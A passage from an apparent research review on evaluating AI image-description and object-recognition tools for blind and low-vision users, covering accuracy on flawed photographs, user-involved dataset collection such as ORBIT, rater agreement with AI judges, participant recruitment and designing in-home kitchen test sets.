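| Rotation only | 55 | 89.1% | 87.3% | 70.9% | 34.5% |
| Blur and framing | 242 | 71.1% | 67.8% | 36.4% | 35.5% |
| Blur and rotation | 75 | 57.3% | 66.7% | 36.0% | 18.7% |
| Framing and rotation | 146 | 77.4% | 70.5% | 47.3% | 28.1% |
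| Blur, framing and rotation | 132 | 63.6% | 65.2% | 27.3% | 15.9% |

GPT-4.1's error rate rose from 1.5% on the clean photographs (11 of 729) to 25.1% on the flawed ones (284 of 1,130). The models correctly identify most of these products in clean photographs that blind people took, so unfamiliarity with American groceries explains little of the drop in accuracy.

The clean photographs are also a poor guide to which model to choose. Molmo identified five more products than Llama in the clean photographs but 90 fewer in the flawed ones, largely because it performs so badly on rotated images. A developer who wanted a model that could run privately on the user's own machine might choose Molmo based on the clean results and end up with the less accurate model for flawed photographs.

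Some rows are too small for fine comparisons. GPT-4.1's 89.1% on rotated photographs comes from only 55 pictures, and its 95% interval, about 78% to 95%, overlaps with the interval for blur alone, about 71% to 84%. The set also has only four photographs that at least four workers agreed were too dark, so the test provides almost no evidence about the dim kitchens that caused trouble for recipe tracking.

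### Separating the effects of the flaws

The clean and flawed photographs show somewhat different packaging. Rounded labels, as on cans and bottles, appear in 47% of the clean set and 29% of the flawed set. Large panels of text, such as nutrition tables, appear in 5% of the clean set and 12% of the flawed set. If text panels are harder to identify, some of the drop in accuracy could come from the packaging rather than the flaws in the photographs.

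Garg and colleagues used logistic regression to separate these influences. The method estimates how each characteristic changes the odds of a correct caption while the others stay the same. The odds are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong, so an accuracy of 80% means odds of 4. The basic equation is

ln(odds) = a + b₁ × blur + b₂ × framing + b₃ × rotation + interactions,

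where each flaw is 1 if at least two people reported it and 0 otherwise. In a regression on all 7,436 captions, which also included the two packaging characteristics, text panels lowered the odds by 43.5% and rounded labels had no clear effect on their own. All three flaws still lowered the odds sharply. That regression appears to treat the captions as independent, although four of them describe each photograph, so its results look more certain than they are.

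The researchers also fitted a separate regression for each model. Blur lowered GPT-4.1's odds of a correct answer by 93.8%, framing by 91.8% and rotation by 86.8%. Rotation did the most harm to Molmo, lowering its odds by 91.5%. GPT-4.1 is still 79% accurate on blurred photographs, because its odds start at about 61 (98.4% accuracy) and blur lowers them to about 3.8.

An interaction is the difference between the combined effect of two flaws and the effect you would predict from each alone. Blur multiplies GPT-4.1's odds by 0.062 and bad framing multiplies them by 0.082. Without an interaction, a photograph with both flaws would have odds of

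61 × 0.062 × 0.082 ≈ 0.31,

or an accuracy of 24%. The interaction term multiplies this by 7.7, which gives odds of 2.4 and an accuracy of about 70%, close to the 71.1% in the table. The second flaw does less damage than it would on its own, perhaps because blur has already hidden some of the text that bad framing would cut off.

Interactions can look different in percentage points, which matter more to users, than in a regression. Blur alone lowers GPT-4.1's accuracy by 20.2 percentage points and rotation alone lowers it by 9.4, so adding the two drops predicts 68.9% accuracy on photographs with both. Actual accuracy is 57.3%, so the combined drop is larger than the two separate drops added together, although the regression suggests the opposite. Only 75 photographs have both problems, so either result could be due to chance.

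Massiceti, Longden and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users*, found that CLIP recognised badly framed pictures in one collection more easily than well-framed ones. The people filming had followed instructions to start close to the object and then move back, so the badly framed pictures were also the close-ups. Regression can adjust only for recorded variables, and Garg and colleagues had no measure of distance, so similar differences could affect their estimates.

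### Weighting the results by how common flaws are

The test set is 39% clean, but that proportion is a product of the selection and says little about anyone's camera roll. A better basis for weighting the scores is the 8,031 photographs that Garg and colleagues had classed as clean or flawed before selecting products, of which 32% were clean and 68% flawed. With a rounded split of 30% to 70%, GPT-4.1's overall accuracy is

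0.3 × 98.5 + 0.7 × 74.9 = 82.0%.

The same calculation gives 79% for Gemini, 57% for Llama and 51% for Molmo. If half of someone's photographs were flawed, GPT-4.1's figure would be 87%.

These estimates leave out the 6,367 photographs between the clean and flawed groups. If GPT-4.1's accuracy on them fell between its clean and flawed scores, its accuracy on all 14,398 photographs would be between 79% and 90%. This also assumes that the results for packaged products apply to the other photographs with text.

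The more serious omission is photographs that people could not recognise. The final set included only flawed photographs that at least four of the five workers could describe, so the test understates the difficulty of daily use. If 14.8% of a user's photographs were unrecognisable, as in VizWiz overall, and GPT-4.1 identified none of them, its accuracy would fall from 82% to 70%. Photographs of medicines may be even harder to recognise. Garg and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of 265 VizWiz photographs of medication packaging, of which only 46% were legible.

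Daily use could be easier than this for two reasons. First, most survey respondents took two or three photographs to get the information they wanted, so a user who realises that one picture is bad can take another. However, only six of the 86 respondents were very or extremely confident that they could tell why a photograph had failed. Second, VizWiz dates from 2010, and newer phones may produce fewer blurred pictures.

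### Artificial and natural flaws

Testers can also create flaws by editing clean images. This is inexpensive, and it isolates the effect of a flaw better than real photographs can, because the product, distance and background stay the same. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) applied 49 kinds of alteration, most at three strengths, and tested 11 openly available models.

How bad an image looked was a poor guide to how hard it was for a model. On a general multiple-choice test, severe darkening lowered the accuracy of nine of the models by an average of 1.6 percentage points, while mild "glass blur", which distorts an image as textured glass would, lowered it by 8.1. *Beyond Feature Fidelity* (2026) also found that its unadapted model answered more questions correctly with the strongest overexposure (60.5%) than with mild overexposure (56.8%).

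Artificial flaws can differ a lot from the ones that users produce. Saxena and colleagues turned images upside down by mirroring them, which lowered accuracy by 10.3 points. But this also mirrors the text, which doesn't happen when someone holds a tin the wrong way up. Their alterations include masks over parts of the image but no simple crop that cuts off the edge of an object, although bad framing is the most common flaw in VizWiz. Real flaws also often occur together. In Garg and colleagues' set of flawed photographs, 59% had more than one flaw.

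Chiu and colleagues tested, on the VizWiz photographs, five existing programs for rating image quality. None could separate the recognisable photographs from the unrecognisable ones. The researchers suggest that this is partly because artificial blur and compression differ from the effects of poor focus, lighting and framing. A model they trained on the VizWiz labels found 75% of the unrecognisable photographs.

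The effect of natural blur also varies between collections of photographs. Massiceti and colleagues estimated that blur lowered the accuracy of 25 versions of CLIP by an average of 11 points in one collection of blind and low-vision users' images, but by only 1 point in VizWiz. An effect measured in one collection may therefore not apply to another app or group of users.

Artificial flaws are still useful for training. *Quality-Agnostic Image Captioning to Safely Assist People* (2023) describes a captioning model that improved modestly after training on pictures with added noise. *Robust-R1* (2025) reports that a newer model trained on artificial flaws outperformed its competitors on a benchmark of real-world degradation.

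### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of Garg and colleagues' test with a 2026 model. The nearest evidence is from *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026), which tested GPT-5.2 on artificially blurred scientific figures. The model's descriptions scored 91.6 for quality on the original figures. The score fell to 88.9 when the model could work out the blurred information from context, and to 81.7 when it could not.

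These scores are for scientific figures, and GPT-4o marked the answers, so they can't be used to predict how GPT-5.2 would do on VizWiz. But the same distinction applies to household products. Newer models may well get better at recognising a blurred Cheerios box from its colours and cartoon bee. They will have more trouble with a photograph in Garg and colleagues' set that shows a blue 12-pack with the word "zero" but not the name Sprite. GPT-4.1 guessed Dr Pepper, and the other three models guessed Pepsi. Unless something else in the picture identifies the brand, a better model should ask the user to move the camera.

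## Involving people with vision impairments in the design of the evaluation

Garg and colleagues drew on a survey of users when they wrote their strict rule for marking captions. If the sighted researchers had written the rule on their own, "a package of meat" might have counted as correct. Users can change an evaluation at many other points, from choosing the tasks to deciding whether to release a product.

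### From choosing tasks to deciding on release

A team that chooses tasks without involving users is limited to tasks that sighted people can imagine. In *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?*, Kim, An and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini write requests that a blind pedestrian might make about photographs of streets. Sighted annotators then removed unnatural ones, such as "Look in the mirror". The two annotators who judged each request agreed only 62% of the time. Blind and low-vision participants later checked the quality of the requests, but this check would not reveal which requests were missing.

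The omissions become obvious when people bring their own material. White canes, for example, rarely appear in image collections made by sighted people, yet blind people often choose them when filming their belongings. Omissions can also show up after people buy a product. *Not Seeing the Whole Picture* (Kosa, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which more than 35% of the assistive devices that people with disabilities bought ended up unused or abandoned. A poor choice of tasks explains only part of this, since cost and stigma also contribute.

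Users also know what makes an answer useful. The six blind and low-vision people in Kim and colleagues' first pilot wanted a brief overview followed by details, with distances in metres or steps. They had little use for GPT-4o mini's repeated generic warnings to watch out for cars. In interviews for *Audo-Sight* (Bradshaw, Riahi Alam and colleagues, 2026), which describes an assistant on smart glasses, users wanted speech that began quickly and could be sped up, sometimes to twice the normal rate or more. They also needed the system to recognise urgency. A traveller looking for a departure gate needs a short answer at once, while someone asking about a menu can wait for a full one. An evaluation without such criteria gives full marks to a true answer that arrives too late, so a system can score well even when its users interrupt it or have to ask again.

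Researchers who skip the pilot tend to find out that their instructions don't work when data are missing and participants drop out, and they may blame the participants. If sighted people collect the data, the images are likely to be sharper and better centred than those users take themselves, and accuracy falls on users' own recordings.

Participants can also correct researchers' interpretations. *The ORBIT India Dataset* (India, Grayson and colleagues, 2026) describes a blind woman who filmed objects in the dark, hoping the app would learn to recognise them in low light. Another participant labelled their glasses "lamps" to get round a typing problem with TalkBack, Android's screen reader. Researchers who had only the files would probably have recorded a lighting fault and a wrong label. A long list of unexplained "user errors" suggests that researchers didn't ask participants about them.

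Before release, someone has to decide how many errors are acceptable for each use. Developers who decide alone may rely on a warning to prevent dangerous uses, but many of the people Garg and colleagues surveyed used AI to read medication labels despite such warnings. A panel of users could set the limits before anyone sees the results. The panel might accept one misidentified soup tin in twenty but no invented dosages.

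### How blind and low-vision people made the ORBIT dataset

ORBIT (Object Recognition for Blind Image Training) is a public collection of phone videos for building and testing teachable object recognisers, which are apps that learn to recognise a person's own keys or mug from a few examples the person films. In *Disability-first Dataset Creation*, Theodorou, Massiceti and colleagues (2021) describe how they collected it. They use "disability-first" to mean that a dataset should serve disabled people from the start and other people later, rather than being adapted from a mainstream dataset.

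The researchers began with a pilot in the homes of eight blind and low-vision people. In 90 minutes, each person filmed five objects, making training videos to teach the app and testing videos to check what it had learned. Participants framed objects well when they started close and slowly drew the phone away. For the testing videos, some panned across the scene until the object was in view and then held still. They knew where the object was because they had put it there, so these videos always ended with it in the picture. A model could have learned that objects appear in the last few seconds.

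The main collection began in the UK in May 2020. The researchers asked each person for ten objects, including two large or immovable ones, and eight videos of each, in return for a £50 voucher. They hoped for 100 collectors and got 48. Another 64 people showed interest but sent nothing. Of these, 43 stopped after receiving the long, detailed instructions, and 21 downloaded the app but never recorded. Many collectors found it hard to think of ten objects, although this had seemed easy in the pilot. Only two people submitted ten complete objects, and 17 submitted none. About one in six collectors sent no testing videos, so the researchers could not evaluate a recogniser trained on their objects.

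The researchers then measured how much they could reduce participants' work without harming the model. The model's accuracy was 43.6% with two training videos per object, 46.6% with four and 46.3% with six, so they asked for five training videos per object instead of six. Training on at most five objects per person instead of up to 11 lowered accuracy from 46.3% to 41.2%, but they accepted this loss so that they could ask each person for only five objects.

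They also dropped the panning videos, on which accuracy was 27.2%. The object was out of view for much of each video, and sighted annotators would have had to mark when it appeared. Dropping these videos saved everyone work, but some pilot participants had panned without being told to, and someone looking for lost keys may well do the same. The change therefore made the test easier, possibly easier than real use.

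Other changes brought the test closer to real life. In the second round of instructions, people were asked to record the testing videos first, where they normally kept the object, so they no longer had to invent a scene. The app gave recording instructions when they were needed and showed when someone had filmed enough. This helped with "over-collecting", where people who worried about quality made more or longer videos than necessary.

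The second phase ran in several English-speaking countries between October 2020 and January 2021 and attracted 52 collectors, against a revised goal of 125. At first, the researchers gave £25 to a charity for each person who finished, and several collectors complained that they wanted to be paid themselves. In the second round, a charity recruited the collectors, provided technical help and gave each person who finished the equivalent of £25. Collectors sent an average of 31 videos each in that round, compared with 20 in the donation round; a full set was 35. The increase may have come from the payment, the charity's support or both.

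In *ORBIT*, Massiceti, Zintgraf and colleagues (2021) turned the recordings into a benchmark of 3,822 videos of 486 objects. It includes only 77 of the 97 people in the unfiltered dataset because some recordings did not meet the minimum requirements. The researchers tested four learning methods of the time, which correctly identified the object in 65% to 71% of frames when it was alone and in 50% to 54% when it was among other objects. With one method, accuracy for some users was as low as 25%.

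When the researchers trained the same four methods on existing image collections, accuracy on the videos of isolated objects was only 43% to 61%. This supports collecting data from users, but it does not isolate the effect of who held the camera, because the ORBIT training videos also resembled the test videos in format and in the kinds of object they showed.

Theodorou and colleagues end with eight questions for anyone planning a similar project. The first three are whether the project has the resources to support collectors, whether collectors know enough about machine learning to see why each video matters, and whether their community will get something useful in return. The other five concern the balance between the data the model needs and the effort required of people, the use of AI to help with filming, how closely to tie the app to one procedure, support for collectors in other countries,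 and privacy. Planners can easily underestimate the staffing required. Checking 100 videos took about an hour, and bugs were hard to fix remotely on so many devices.

The original app ran only on Apple devices. For the Indian extension in 2023, India and colleagues moved it to Android, which more than 90% of smartphone users in India have, and added Hindi. Twelve collectors filmed 76 objects, including a *belan* (a rolling pin) and a steel drinking glass. One man chose the *belan* because he expected the app to call it a stick. People again struggled to frame large objects, such as a bicycle or a cupboard. The researchers did not test whether the new videos improve a recogniser.

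### Whether automatic scores and sighted raters agree with users

If no users judge the outputs, developers can improve a score without making the descriptions more useful. In *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility* (2022), 16 blind and low-vision people and 59 sighted people rated descriptions of images in Wikipedia articles. On the 68 descriptions that both groups rated, the groups' average ratings correlated for every question, so sighted raters could roughly tell good descriptions from bad ones. However, blind and low-vision people tended to prefer longer descriptions, while length made no difference to sighted people's ratings. In *ContextRef* (2023), sighted people's ratings matched those of blind and low-vision people slightly better after the sighted people had seen the image.

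The study also tested CLIPScore, which uses CLIP to rate a description's quality by how well it matches the image. CLIPScore could detect when the researchers had paired an image with the wrong description. But its correlation with blind and low-vision people's overall ratings was only 0.075, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Taking account of the article around the image raised the correlation to 0.201. Other automatic scores compare a description with one that a person wrote. Kapur and Kreiss found in *Reference-Based Metrics Are Biased Against Blind and Low-Vision Users’ Image Description Preferences* that these scores are biased against what blind and low-vision users prefer.

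AI judges have since become much better. In *AD4EDU*, Psychias and Gao (2026) asked four blind and low-vision raters in Switzerland to compare 400 pairs of audio descriptions (spoken accounts of what appears on screen) for university lectures. The researchers also wrote a standard of 45 rules, mostly based on professional guidelines, and scored each description against them. The table shows how often each automatic method chose the same description as each rater, excluding ties. Guessing would match a rater's choice about 50% of the time.

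| Method | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 47.6% | 56.0% | 54.7% | 55.5% |
| Fixed checks of the rules | 45.3% | 45.5% | 51.4% | 42.8% |
| GPT-5.5 applying the rules | 72.6% | 53.7% | 67.2% | 60.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.5% | 56.3% | 74.5% | 62.1% |
| GPT-5.6 | 73.5% | 57.1% | 73.7% | 65.0% |

The raters also often disagreed with each other. On average, the other three agreed with any given rater on 64.1% of pairs, about as often as Claude Opus 5 (65.6%) and GPT-5.6 (67.4%) did. On the 57 pairs where all four raters agreed, every method based on an AI judge matched them more than 87% of the time. An AI judge can therefore approximate a preference that users share, but where users differ, a single score hides the disagreement. Four raters are too few to show how common each preference is.

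GPT-5.5 agreed with the raters on 89.1% of choices about whether a description explained what the lecturer meant by words like "this". It agreed on only 16.5% of choices about length, because the rules favoured shorter descriptions and the raters usually wanted the longer one. However, the raters heard each description on its own, so a long one never covered up part of the lecture. Participants in Kim and colleagues' study had mixed views on how much detail they wanted outdoors. Evaluators should therefore ask about length during the task.

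People who can't see an image often can't tell whether a fluent description of it is true, and *CANVAS* (2026) cites research showing that blind users trust captions too much when the wording sounds certain. In *Mind The Gap (MTG-AD)* (2026), eight sighted raters therefore checked audio descriptions against the video, while seven blind and low-vision people judged how well the descriptions worked for a listener. The best automatic score for descriptiveness had a rank correlation of 0.58 with the listeners' ratings. For accuracy, the correlation was 0.24, which could easily be chance with 28 ratings. Even a perfect correlation would have shown only that the score predicts how accurate a description sounds to listeners.

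### Sighted stand-ins, blindfolds and ready-made images

Researchers often replace users with sighted people, who sometimes wear a blindfold, or with existing images. Safety is a good reason for this when an untested system might send someone into traffic. Participants with vision impairments are also scarce. *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility* recruited sighted people through an online work platform but had to find blind participants through email lists, because such platforms are inaccessible to blind workers. Existing images also make a test repeatable.

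Blindfolded sighted people are poor substitutes for blind people. They haven't had time to learn to use a cane, follow rapid synthetic speech or organise a kitchen by touch, so they may do worse than blind users. They may also do better at some tasks, because they saw the room before putting on the blindfold and know what a well-framed photograph looks like. Since the errors can go in either direction, researchers can't correct for them with a fixed adjustment. Tests with blindfolded people also don't show how well a system works for people with low vision, who combine the sight they have with what the system describes.

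Sears and Hanson (2011), in *Representing Users in Accessibility Research*, argued that accessibility studies too often failed to include representative users, although researchers elsewhere in human-computer interaction took including them for granted. They called for higher standards for choosing and describing participants.

Blindness simulation can also distort the views of the people who try it. Silverman, Gwinn and Van Boven (2015), in *Stumbling in Their Shoes*, found that people who had simulated blindness judged blind people less capable of work and independent living than did people who had not. This is probably because a short simulation resembles the first minutes of sight loss, before a person has adapted. A developer who tests an app by simulating blindness may overestimate how much help users need and fill the app with instructions they don't want.

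Evaluations that use ready-made images don't test how people aim the camera and retake photographs, and selecting the images can remove other difficulties. Kim and colleagues, for example, kept only street scenes that sighted annotators could make out and that contained at least five detectable objects. This would have excluded a blurred picture of a kerb, which a blind pedestrian could easily take.

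Using sighted people as stand-ins is defensible when the answer does not depend on the experience of having a vision impairment. They can check whether a label really says 5 mg or whether the bicycle is on the left. They can also rehearse a route to find hazards and broken equipment before a blind participant walks it. Kim and colleagues had blind and low-vision participants rate how afraid a description made them feel and whether they could act on it. Sighted annotators can't judge fear on someone else's behalf, so the researchers sensibly had them score things they could see, such as direction, distance, hazards and hallucinations.

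When sighted stand-ins check the directions and distances in a system's descriptions, users with vision impairments should also judge a random sample of the same outputs, to show whether correct directions and distances make a description useful. Stand-ins cannot provide evidence about trust, effort, preference or how long a task takes a blind person. Researchers who use them should say so in the study's title and summary, so that readers don't mistake "participants completed the route" for a result about users.

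### Recruiting participants

A quota sets how many people from each group a study must include. The table gives an example for a test with 24 participants and compares it with the 12 people who contributed to ORBIT India.

| Characteristic | Example quota for 24 people | The 12 ORBIT India collectors |
|---|---|---|
| Vision | 6 with no light perception, 6 blind with some sight, 12 with low vision | 11 totally blind, 1 partially sighted |
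| Age | 6 aged 18–39, 8 aged 40–64, 10 aged 65 or over | All aged 18–37 |
| Onset | 8 in early childhood, 10 later, 6 within the past three years | 8 from birth, 4 later |
| Experience with AI | 8 with little or none, 8 occasional users, 8 daily users | All familiar with object-recognition apps |
| Country | 12 in each of two countries | All in India, 11 of them from the largest cities |

In the example, older people have the most places because most vision impairment occurs later in life. People with no light perception have more places than their share of the population because aiming a camera is likely to be hardest for them. A product for schoolchildren would need different numbers.

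Each row is a separate quota, because combining them all would create 162 kinds of participant (3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2), far more than 24 people could represent. Recruiters should watch for characteristics that occur together. If all the daily AI users are young and blind from birth, researchers cannot separate the effect of practice from the effects of age and onset. A group of six, like the 12 kitchens in the recipe test, can reveal problems but is too small to give a precise accuracy figure.

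Eligibility rules can exclude people before recruitment starts. Collectors for ORBIT India had to own an Android phone with about 700 MB of free storage and have used TalkBack regularly for more than a year. These rules made remote collection practical, but they excluded beginners and people who share a phone. India and colleagues suggest shared devices, free Wi-Fi hotspots and sending files by Bluetooth where internet access is expensive.

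People must be able to read the consent form and instructions without help from a sighted relative. ORBIT's organisers sent an accessible document and took consent in the app, while Psychias and Gao designed their rating tool for screen readers from the start. Some people will need large print, braille or a phone call instead. Consent to share images is harder to get, because contributors may not know what they have photographed. India and colleagues (2024) describe AccessShare, which gives blind contributors a short description of each image and mentions blur or possible private information before they decide whether to share it. The paper presents this as a question of control over one's own data.

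Pay varies widely and is sometimes very low. Psychias and Gao's four raters each judged 400 pairs without pay. ORBIT India offered 500 rupees (about £5) for work that took 3.5 hours on average, or roughly £1.40 an hour. Collectors could instead choose six months' access to the app's object-finding feature. Three people had this access, and the researchers interviewed two of them, neither of whom had used it. It is fairer to pay people money for all their time, including time spent reading instructions, fixing the app and repeating failed recordings, and to pay for partial work if they stop early. In some countries the payment can affect disability benefits, so organisers should discuss this with participants beforehand.

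Even a well-paid study can attract mostly expert users. Theodorou and colleagues were surprised that their first collectors seemed to be older, tech-savvy people who already used AI apps. Advertising on social media and through a company's email to users of its assistive technology probably contributed. Experts are more likely to know how to frame an object, when to take another picture and which answers to doubt. A test with only experts may overestimate how well a product works for someone who installs it after losing their sight at 70. Eye clinics, rehabilitation services and local groups can help researchers reach such people. Studies should also report results separately for beginners, who may need more time and help to finish.

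## Recording a test set in users' homes

A test set recorded in homes should cover the conditions users live with and document them well enough to explain errors. Li and colleagues gave conflicting accounts of the light in the kitchen where OSCAR scored lowest, and measuring it would have helped settle the question. Cooking is a good example because it combines a fixed sequence of steps with a lot of searching, label reading and improvisation. Suppose a team wants to test a kitchen assistant that tracks the steps of a recipe and answers the cook's questions.

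### Finding out what people need help with

Before recording whole cooking sessions, the team can ask people to record the moments when they want help. For *Everyday visual demands of people with low vision* (2020), Starke, Golubova and colleagues lent 32 people aged 18 to 87 spectacles with a built-in video camera for about a week. Whenever participants would have used "a perfect sight aid", they switched the camera on, looked at the object and described what they were trying to do.

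The recordings contained 612 small tasks. About half involved reading, 58% took place at home and 75% lasted no more than five minutes. Participants needed help with 29% of the tasks or could not do them at all. Meal preparation made up only 3% of the tasks, but 59% of participants recorded each of three tasks that can be part of cooking: looking for something on a crowded shelf, reading a package label, and using the dials or buttons on an appliance. A test of a kitchen assistant should therefore include finding the ingredients and setting the oven as well as following the recipe.

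People recorded between 3 and 68 tasks each, and the most active person supplied 11% of the total. Meal preparation ranked sixth by number of tasks but 32nd by number of people who recorded it, probably because a few keen cooks recorded it often. A team choosing what to test should look at both rankings.

The recorded share of tasks done at home may also be too high, because some participants may have left the camera off when they went out. Golubova, Starke and colleagues interviewed the same participants afterwards for *Design considerations for the ideal low vision aid* (2021), and half said the spectacles made them self-conscious in front of other people. Only one of the 32 participants met WHO's threshold for blindness, so a team would need to repeat the exercise with people who have no light perception.

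### What to vary, measure and leave free

At least nine things vary between cooking sessions. Even with only two versions of each, recording every combination would take 512 sessions (2⁹). The team therefore has to choose a few to vary on purpose and deal with the others with less effort.

| Source of variation | Decision | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| Vision level | Vary | Recruits to a quota |
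| Dish | Vary | Records one dish that the cook chooses and one that every home cooks |
| Time of day | Vary | Records in daylight and after sunset |
| Camera position | Keep the same | Uses one type of mount and measures what it captures |
| Light | Measure | Takes readings where the cook works |
| Clutter | Measure | Photographs the worktop and floor |
| Tools | Leave free | Lists what the cook used |
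| Routine | Leave free | Labels the order of actions afterwards |
| Interruptions | Leave free | Labels when each one starts and ends |

Tools, routine and interruptions should stay as they are because they are much of what makes a home different from a laboratory. When Huh and colleagues tested their cooking assistant in eight homes, two researchers brought the ingredients and spare kitchen tools. That made sense for comparing two kinds of help with the same recipes, but in a test set it would remove much of the searching through cupboards and some of the substitutions that confuse a step tracker. Paying for the ingredients a few days ahead is better because it lets the cook put them away in the usual places.

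### A sampling grid with three sessions per home

In this example, each person cooks three times at home: a dish of their choice in daylight, a vegetable omelette in daylight, and the same kind of omelette after sunset. OSCAR recorded only one session per home. With three, the team can begin to separate the effects of the dish and the light from those of the cook.

| Home | Cook's vision | First session | Second session | Third session |
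|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No light perception | Own dish, day | Omelette, day | Omelette, evening |
| 2 | Low vision | Own dish, day | Omelette, evening | Omelette, day |
| 3 | Blind with some sight | Omelette, day | Own dish, day | Omelette, evening |
| 4 | No light perception | Omelette, day | Omelette, evening | Own dish, day |
| 5 | Low vision | Omelette, evening | Own dish, day | Omelette, day |
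| 6 | Blind with some sight | Omelette, evening | Omelette, day | Own dish, day |

Comparing the two omelette sessions in a home shows how accuracy changes after dark with the same cook, kitchen and recipe, and comparing the two daytime sessions shows how much accuracy depends on the dish. People get quicker at a recipe the second time and more used to the camera by the third session, so the grid uses each of the six possible session orders once to keep practice from favouring one type of session.

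At 30 minutes each, these 18 sessions would produce about nine hours of video. For comparison, EPIC-KITCHENS-100, a large collection of unscripted kitchen activity, has 100 hours from 37 people in 45 kitchens, according to *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (2026). Six homes would be enough to test the procedure, but the number needed for a final result depends on how precise that result has to be.

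The team should schedule evening sessions relative to sunset rather than at a fixed hour, since a kitchen at six o'clock may be bright in June and dark in December. *A Study of Environmental Factors in Low Vision Rehabilitation* (Øien, 2022) describes a Danish project that assessed lighting for particular activities in the homes of 60 people with vision impairments and had to consider seasonal daylight. A cook with no light perception may also leave the lights off. The researcher shouldn't switch them on, because the assistant will have to work in dark kitchens too, if only by asking the user to turn on a light.

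Each session can follow the same procedure:

1. The day before, ask the cook not to tidy up for the visit. Offer a folder or drawer for private papers.
2. On arrival, leave the lamps and blinds as they are. Measure the light at the chopping board, hob and sink, and photograph the worktop and floor.
3. Set up a second camera on a shelf or tripod with a view of the whole work area. Labellers will use it to see what happened when the worn camera pointed elsewhere, but the model will never receive its images.
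4. Let the cook put on the worn camera by following the instructions that a user of the product would get. Check that it is recording, but don't correct its aim.
5. Wait in another room, within earshot in case the cook calls for help. The cook can pause both cameras at any time.
6. When the cook has finished, measure the light again and note any lamps or blinds that have changed.
7. Play back a few seconds from each camera before leaving. Then ask the cook about any unusual moments and about anything they want to delete.

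If sighted researchers straightened a badly aimed camera, the recordings would be better framed than those a blind person would make alone. If a pilot shows that the camera often misses the worktop, the team should improve the mount or the instructions and keep the failed recordings as evidence.

Participants have to be able to use the equipment without sight. Starke and colleagues glued raised stickers to the spectacles' record button and charging connectors, and the device vibrated to give feedback. They also had each participant carry out set tasks with it before taking it home. They still lost three people's recordings because the staff who handed out the equipment made mistakes, which is a good reason to do the playback check.

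### Logging light, clutter and framing

Light falling on a surface is measured in lux, and guidelines typically recommend 50 to 750 lux for offices. The researcher lays the sensor of an inexpensive digital meter flat on the chopping board, steps back to avoid casting a shadow, and writes down the reading. That reading won't show whether there is a bright window behind the food, so the log also needs a note of the type of light (natural, artificial, mixed or backlit). The notes should supplement the meter rather than replace it, because when two members of Starke's team independently coded 27 scenes, they agreed on the type of light in only 72% of them.

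The rest of the log can follow *Ego-1K* (2026), which describes a collection of first-person videos. Its fields include the type of lighting, the wearer's head motion and whether another person is present. It groups light levels into bands, and the lowest band among its listed examples is 51 to 75 lux. A kitchen in the evening can be darker than that, so the log should keep the actual lux reading.

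The team can borrow from the Home Environment Assessment for the Visually Impaired (HEAVI), a checklist of hazards that could make someone fall, to describe the room itself. Swenor, Yonge and colleagues reduced the checklist to 45 items that inspectors could judge consistently (*Evaluation of the Home Environment Assessment for the Visually Impaired (HEAVI)*, 2016). Because some items apply to several rooms, there are 119 possible hazards per home, 15 of them in the kitchen. Light below 300 lux counts as a hazard. Inspectors also estimate how much of the walkable floor is covered by loose objects (none, 1–25%, 26–50%, 51–75% or 76–100%), and anything over 50% counts as a hazard.

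An occupational therapist and two eye-research technicians, who had only a few hours' training, inspected 20 homes separately. Their total counts agreed well (0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement), but their kitchen counts less so (0.64). They were fairly consistent about low light and heavily cluttered floors, but the researchers dropped a vaguer item about objects in a pathway because agreement on it was too low. For the test set, two people should therefore complete the kitchen items separately in the first few homes and discuss their differences.

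HEAVI was designed to assess fall hazards and leaves out much that matters for cooking and filming. It explicitly excludes the dangers of preparing food, so a kitchen log should add the type of hob, any tactile marks on the dials, and where the cook keeps knives and puts hot pans. The same percentage bands can describe clutter on the worktop. HEAVI's items on bare bulbs, uncovered windows and shiny worktops are also useful because all three can cause glare in a video.

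The team should keep the answers to individual items, because the total number of hazards predicts little. In *The Relationship Between the Home Environment and Falls for Older Adults*, Swenor, Mihailovic and Ramulu (2020) followed 245 people in a glaucoma study for an average of 31 months. Hazard counts were not associated with falls, but people with ten times as much light at home had a 35% lower rate of falls. In *Relationship between home environment features and difficulty in instrumental activities*, Banerjee, Mihailovic and colleagues (2026) studied 174 people with suspected or diagnosed glaucoma. Better lighting was associated with less difficulty in everyday tasks, though the result was barely statistically significant, and hazard counts were not clearly associated with difficulty. Neither study shows that the lighting itself was responsible, since people with brighter homes may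 differ in other ways.

Framing can be measured by sampling one frame every ten seconds, which gives 180 frames from a 30-minute session. A labeller marks whether each frame shows the whole work area, meaning the cook's hands and whatever they are working on. If 117 frames do, the framing score is 65%. The labeller should mark partial views separately, because a frame that cuts off the far edge of a chopping board may still be usable.

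The team can also use the same 180 frames to measure blur. Software can estimate sharpness from how abruptly brightness changes between neighbouring pixels, but a plain white worktop has few edges and can be scored as blurred even when it is in focus, so a person should check a sample. The team should measure all 180 frames, without replacing blurred ones with sharper neighbours as OSCAR's method did.

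### Whether home lighting changes what people can see

Lighting can affect both the images the assistant gets from the camera and how well the cook can use their remaining sight. In dim light, a camera has to keep its shutter open longer, which blurs moving hands, or amplify a weak signal, which makes the image grainy. The evidence on how lighting affects people's sight seems contradictory at first.

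Bhorade, Perlmutter and colleagues (2013), in *Differences in vision between clinic and home and the effect of lighting*, tested 175 people aged 55 to 90, of whom 126 had glaucoma. Each person took the same tests at a clinic and at home, in random order. Average scores were better in the clinic on every test. Among the people with glaucoma, 29% could read at least two more lines of the distance chart in the clinic than at home. The typical home had 4.3 times less light than the clinic for the distance tests and 2.8 times less for the near tests. Of the factors the researchers examined, lighting had the strongest association with the difference between clinic and home scores on most tests.

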